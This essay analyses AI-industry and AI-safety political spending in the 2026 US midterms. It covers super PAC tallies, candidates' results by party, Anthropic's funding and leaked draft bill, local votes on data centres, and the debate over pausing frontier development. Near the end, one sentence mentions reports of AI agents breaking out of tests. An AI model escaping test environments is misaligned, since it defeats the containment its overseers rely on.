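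Gage's totals come from a tracker run by the news outlet Transformer. The tracker uses federal filings from a list of committees that Transformer's staff chose (*About This Tracker*). White (2026) uses a different list in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, and had already counted $79 million across 68 seats by 3 November. She counted $50.2 million of that as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans.

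Several other published totals count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts the over $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups, not what those groups spent on candidates. Curi's $48 million combines spending by safety groups and individual donors. Sledge's $50.7 million covers only spending in the primaries by the Leading the Future and Public First networks.

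Transfers between affiliated groups can also inflate spending totals. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, but $40 million went to its own Democratic and Republican arms. Adding those payments to the arms' ad spending would count the same money twice. The trackers avoid this by counting independent expenditures, the legal term for a super PAC's own spending for or against a candidate.

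Reported spending varies even for a single race. Leading the Future's network backed Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent $3.2 million there according to Transformer's tracker, nearly $4.1 million according to White, and $4.8 million according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Late filings can't explain why the tracker's figure is the lowest, because Gage took it from the tracker after the other two had appeared. It is more likely that the sources counted different committees, since Building the Future, a recent addition to the network, also spent money on Graham.

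The committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December. They are more likely to reveal new donors than to change the spending totals much, because super PACs must report their advertising within a day during the last weeks of a campaign. The most useful names may be those of people who gave after 14 October, the last day covered by the pre-election reports.

### Results by group and party

All four Democrats Gage lists as Public First's general election candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Four of its five Republicans lost. Leading the Future lost every competitive race that Gage says it entered, though it won many safe ones. The table covers the contested general elections she lists, along with an Arizona race. Leading the Future also supported the Republican in that race, Jay Feely, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*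 (Curi, 2026).

| Supported by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 3 of 3 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 4 won |

The table leaves out two California Democrats. Wiener was running in a safe Democratic seat, and Jimmy Gomez, whom Leading the Future had backed, lost to a democratic socialist. Some of the money spent supporting the candidates in the table went to their primaries rather than the general election.

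Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. The Democrats won whichever network supported them, and eight of the nine Republicans lost. The clearest comparison is Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. If voters had been choosing between industry and safety candidates, Singer should have had the advantage.

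The populists had the best record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost. The usual summary, "11 for 11", counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so ten people lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The ten losses also weren't independent tests of the spending, since a national swing large enough to defeat one vulnerable Republican will usually defeat several.

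Gomez's defeat is the one result that the Democratic wave doesn't explain, because he lost to a challenger from his left. Guardrails had opposed him for having the AI industry's support. Its opposition may have contributed to his defeat, but an incumbent can lose to such a challenger for many reasons. Other Democrats defended his record on AI, and some complained that the group's tactics could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate.

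### Testing the claims of influence

Groups that pick their own races can look powerful by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had done so in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also raised its win rate this way. Its Republican arm spent nearly $1.3 million in total on Gober and another Texan, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that both won their primaries without a run-off, which means neither race was close.

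Primaries are a better test than the general election, since the national wave matters less when everyone on the ballot belongs to the same party. The largest AI fight of the year was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The two big networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, which was 42% of everything they spent on primaries:

21.3 / 50.7 ≈ 0.42

Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, but he lost narrowly to another supporter of AI regulation, Micah Lasher. Lasher is a state legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, and he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

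Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supported Bores's cause, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be right, but Public First also spent about $15 million on his behalf, by Stan's count, which would help most candidates, and the primary result doesn't show how much the backlash and the advertising each contributed.

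Both networks became more cautious after New York. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and the threat to jobs. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

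Polls differed widely on how much voters cared about AI, mostly because they asked different questions. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. A few weeks earlier, fewer than 0.5% had named either as their most important issue in an open-ended question in a *New York Times*/Siena poll, and 3% had called AI the country's most important problem in a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Voters could call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that larger shares than 56% cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They considered it unclear how strongly AI had affected the results.

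Before the vote, Hashim and colleagues judged that AI was not the main issue, but that it fed into worries about corruption, jobs and bills that already favoured Democrats, and that a small group of voters who cared intensely could still matter in a close race. After the results came in, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, similarly judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local contests. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI more weight, crediting anger over data centres with helping several Democrats. The two accounts are compatible if that anger added votes in races that Democrats would mostly have won anyway.

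The best case for the safety groups' influence is that they made politicians less afraid to support AI rules. Leading the Future had hoped that the threat of punishment by a rich opponent would deter politicians from supporting such rules. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving money to candidates because of this prospect. By November the threat looked much weaker, and Hashim expected members of Congress to act accordingly. If he is right, the safety groups gained something from spending heavily even in races they lost, such as Bores's. Legislators' votes on AI in 2027 will be the evidence, though many other things will also have changed by then.

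### Company money on both sides

Anthropic had given Public First's parent body, a non-profit called Public First Action, $40 million by November, and Amodei had given the network's super PACs $1 million of his own. According to Sledge, the company stipulated that nobody could use its money on elections. Koltai's figures show that the non-profit nevertheless passed large sums to its three super PACs, in millions of dollars:

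1.0 + 15.4 + 7.9 = 24.3

If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, that $24.3 million came from other donors, whom American law does not require it to name. The condition also achieves less than it might seem to, because giving a group $40 million for its other work frees more of its remaining money for candidates. Federal filings show how quickly the super PACs spent their money. Defending Our Values PAC (2026) reported that it had raised $5.3 million since January and spent $4.9 million of it by 3 June.

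Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* described this secrecy as awkward for a movement that asks AI companies to open themselves to public scrutiny. The criticism has some credibility because Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety. The article contrasts Public First with Leading the Future, whose biggest donors are on record. But the difference is one of degree, because Leading the Future has its own non-profit with undisclosed donors, Build American AI, according to the tracking site Citation Needed.

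Opponents had long said that regulation would help Anthropic, and some people with no sympathy for Leading the Future now made a similar point. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White said the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against big money in politics, counted both companies among a small group of donors with a clear interest in how the government regulates them.

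Public First's choice of candidates is evidence against the simplest version of this charge. Bores and Wiener wrote laws that impose duties on Anthropic as well as its competitors, and both first proposed much stricter bills than their governors signed. But a company can support rules that are easier for it to follow than for its rivals, so Anthropic's own draft of a federal law is a better guide to what it wants than the choice of candidates.

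On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and it let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws, which was Leading the Future's main demand. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

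The backlash suggests that safety groups will criticise the movement's richest corporate ally when its proposals fall short. It doesn't show what Public First would do in the same position. In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which made the relationship look worse. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the company was warning of existential risks while preparing the largest share offering in history.

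Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff protested. Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor, also regretted his contribution, according to his associate Jay Carney. OpenAI researchers were among the donors on the safety side. The heads of the leading AI companies had stopped signing safety advocates' statements by 2025, but in 2026 the companies' employees became a source of money and pressure. Published reports of AI agents breaking out of tests probably did more to cause this than the name of any super PAC.

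### Ethics groups and data centres

According to Gage, AI ethics groups had influence but no political spending. One likely reason is that American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, and ethics groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League depend heavily on foundation grants. Safety advocates had the same problem, but their millionaire supporters could give to super PACs as individuals. As a result, none of the four groups made discrimination its main cause.

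One idea that ethics researchers had promoted did attract funding. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors blamed people and corporations for AI's harms, and Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together held a similar view. The populists may have reached it without reading any ethics research, since unions were suspicious of employers' technology long before AI ethics existed.

Left-wing populists and Trump supporters, who agreed on little else, both voted against data centres. On election day the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

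These votes are stronger evidence of public opinion than the congressional results, because the question was about data centres and named no party. The places that voted are not a random sample of the country, since people usually organise a ballot measure where a project has already angered them. The 40 wins are also much clearer evidence of opposition to data centres than of views on AI, because someone who votes against a data centre over noise or electricity prices may have no opinion on whether Congress should require tests of frontier models.

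Safety advocates have some common ground with campaigners against data centres, but it is limited. Frontier AI needs enormous computing power, so limits on construction could slow it down. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned American capacity. But a moratorium restricts a hospital's data centre much as it does one used to train the next frontier model, and a developer can build in another state or country. Leicht had feared that popular demands like this would displace those about existential risk. So far the two have mostly coexisted, in different elections.

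### Stopping development or keeping careful developers ahead

Winning made an old disagreement more urgent, because friendlier legislators would soon ask what the movement wanted. Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing for the Center for AI Safety a week after the election, described a clash between advocates who wanted to convince AI developers to stop advancing their systems' capabilities and those who wanted to keep the developers they considered most responsible in the lead.

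The reasoning behind the second strategy is that if the most careful company stops, its less careful rivals will carry on and set the direction of the technology. The journalist Sigal Samuel, whom Hashim and colleagues quoted just before the election, thought this sort of game theory made "a huge gamble seem sophisticated". She compared it to Russian roulette and argued that Anthropic should simply stop. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, accepted the other side's main premise, that a pause by one company can't last long. He still thought such a pause was the right first step, because someone doing a very dangerous thing should stop even if others are doing it.

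Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had supported SB 1047, had a narrower objection. Amodei had proposed that companies slow down together but did not seem willing to go first, and Kokotajlo thought a company that talked about leading by example should. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This partly answered Kokotajlo's objection but fell far short of what Samuel and Irving had asked for, because smaller-scale research continued.

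The dispute divides election allies. Public First would find it hard to campaign for a halt while its parent body takes Anthropic's money, whereas El-Sayed will enter the Senate having promised to seek a ban on superintelligence. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, although President Trump would have to sign it. Both factions could vote for such a bill. They would then argue over how strict the approval standard should be, because a strict enough standard would stop every company, while a looser one would favour the company best prepared for the tests.
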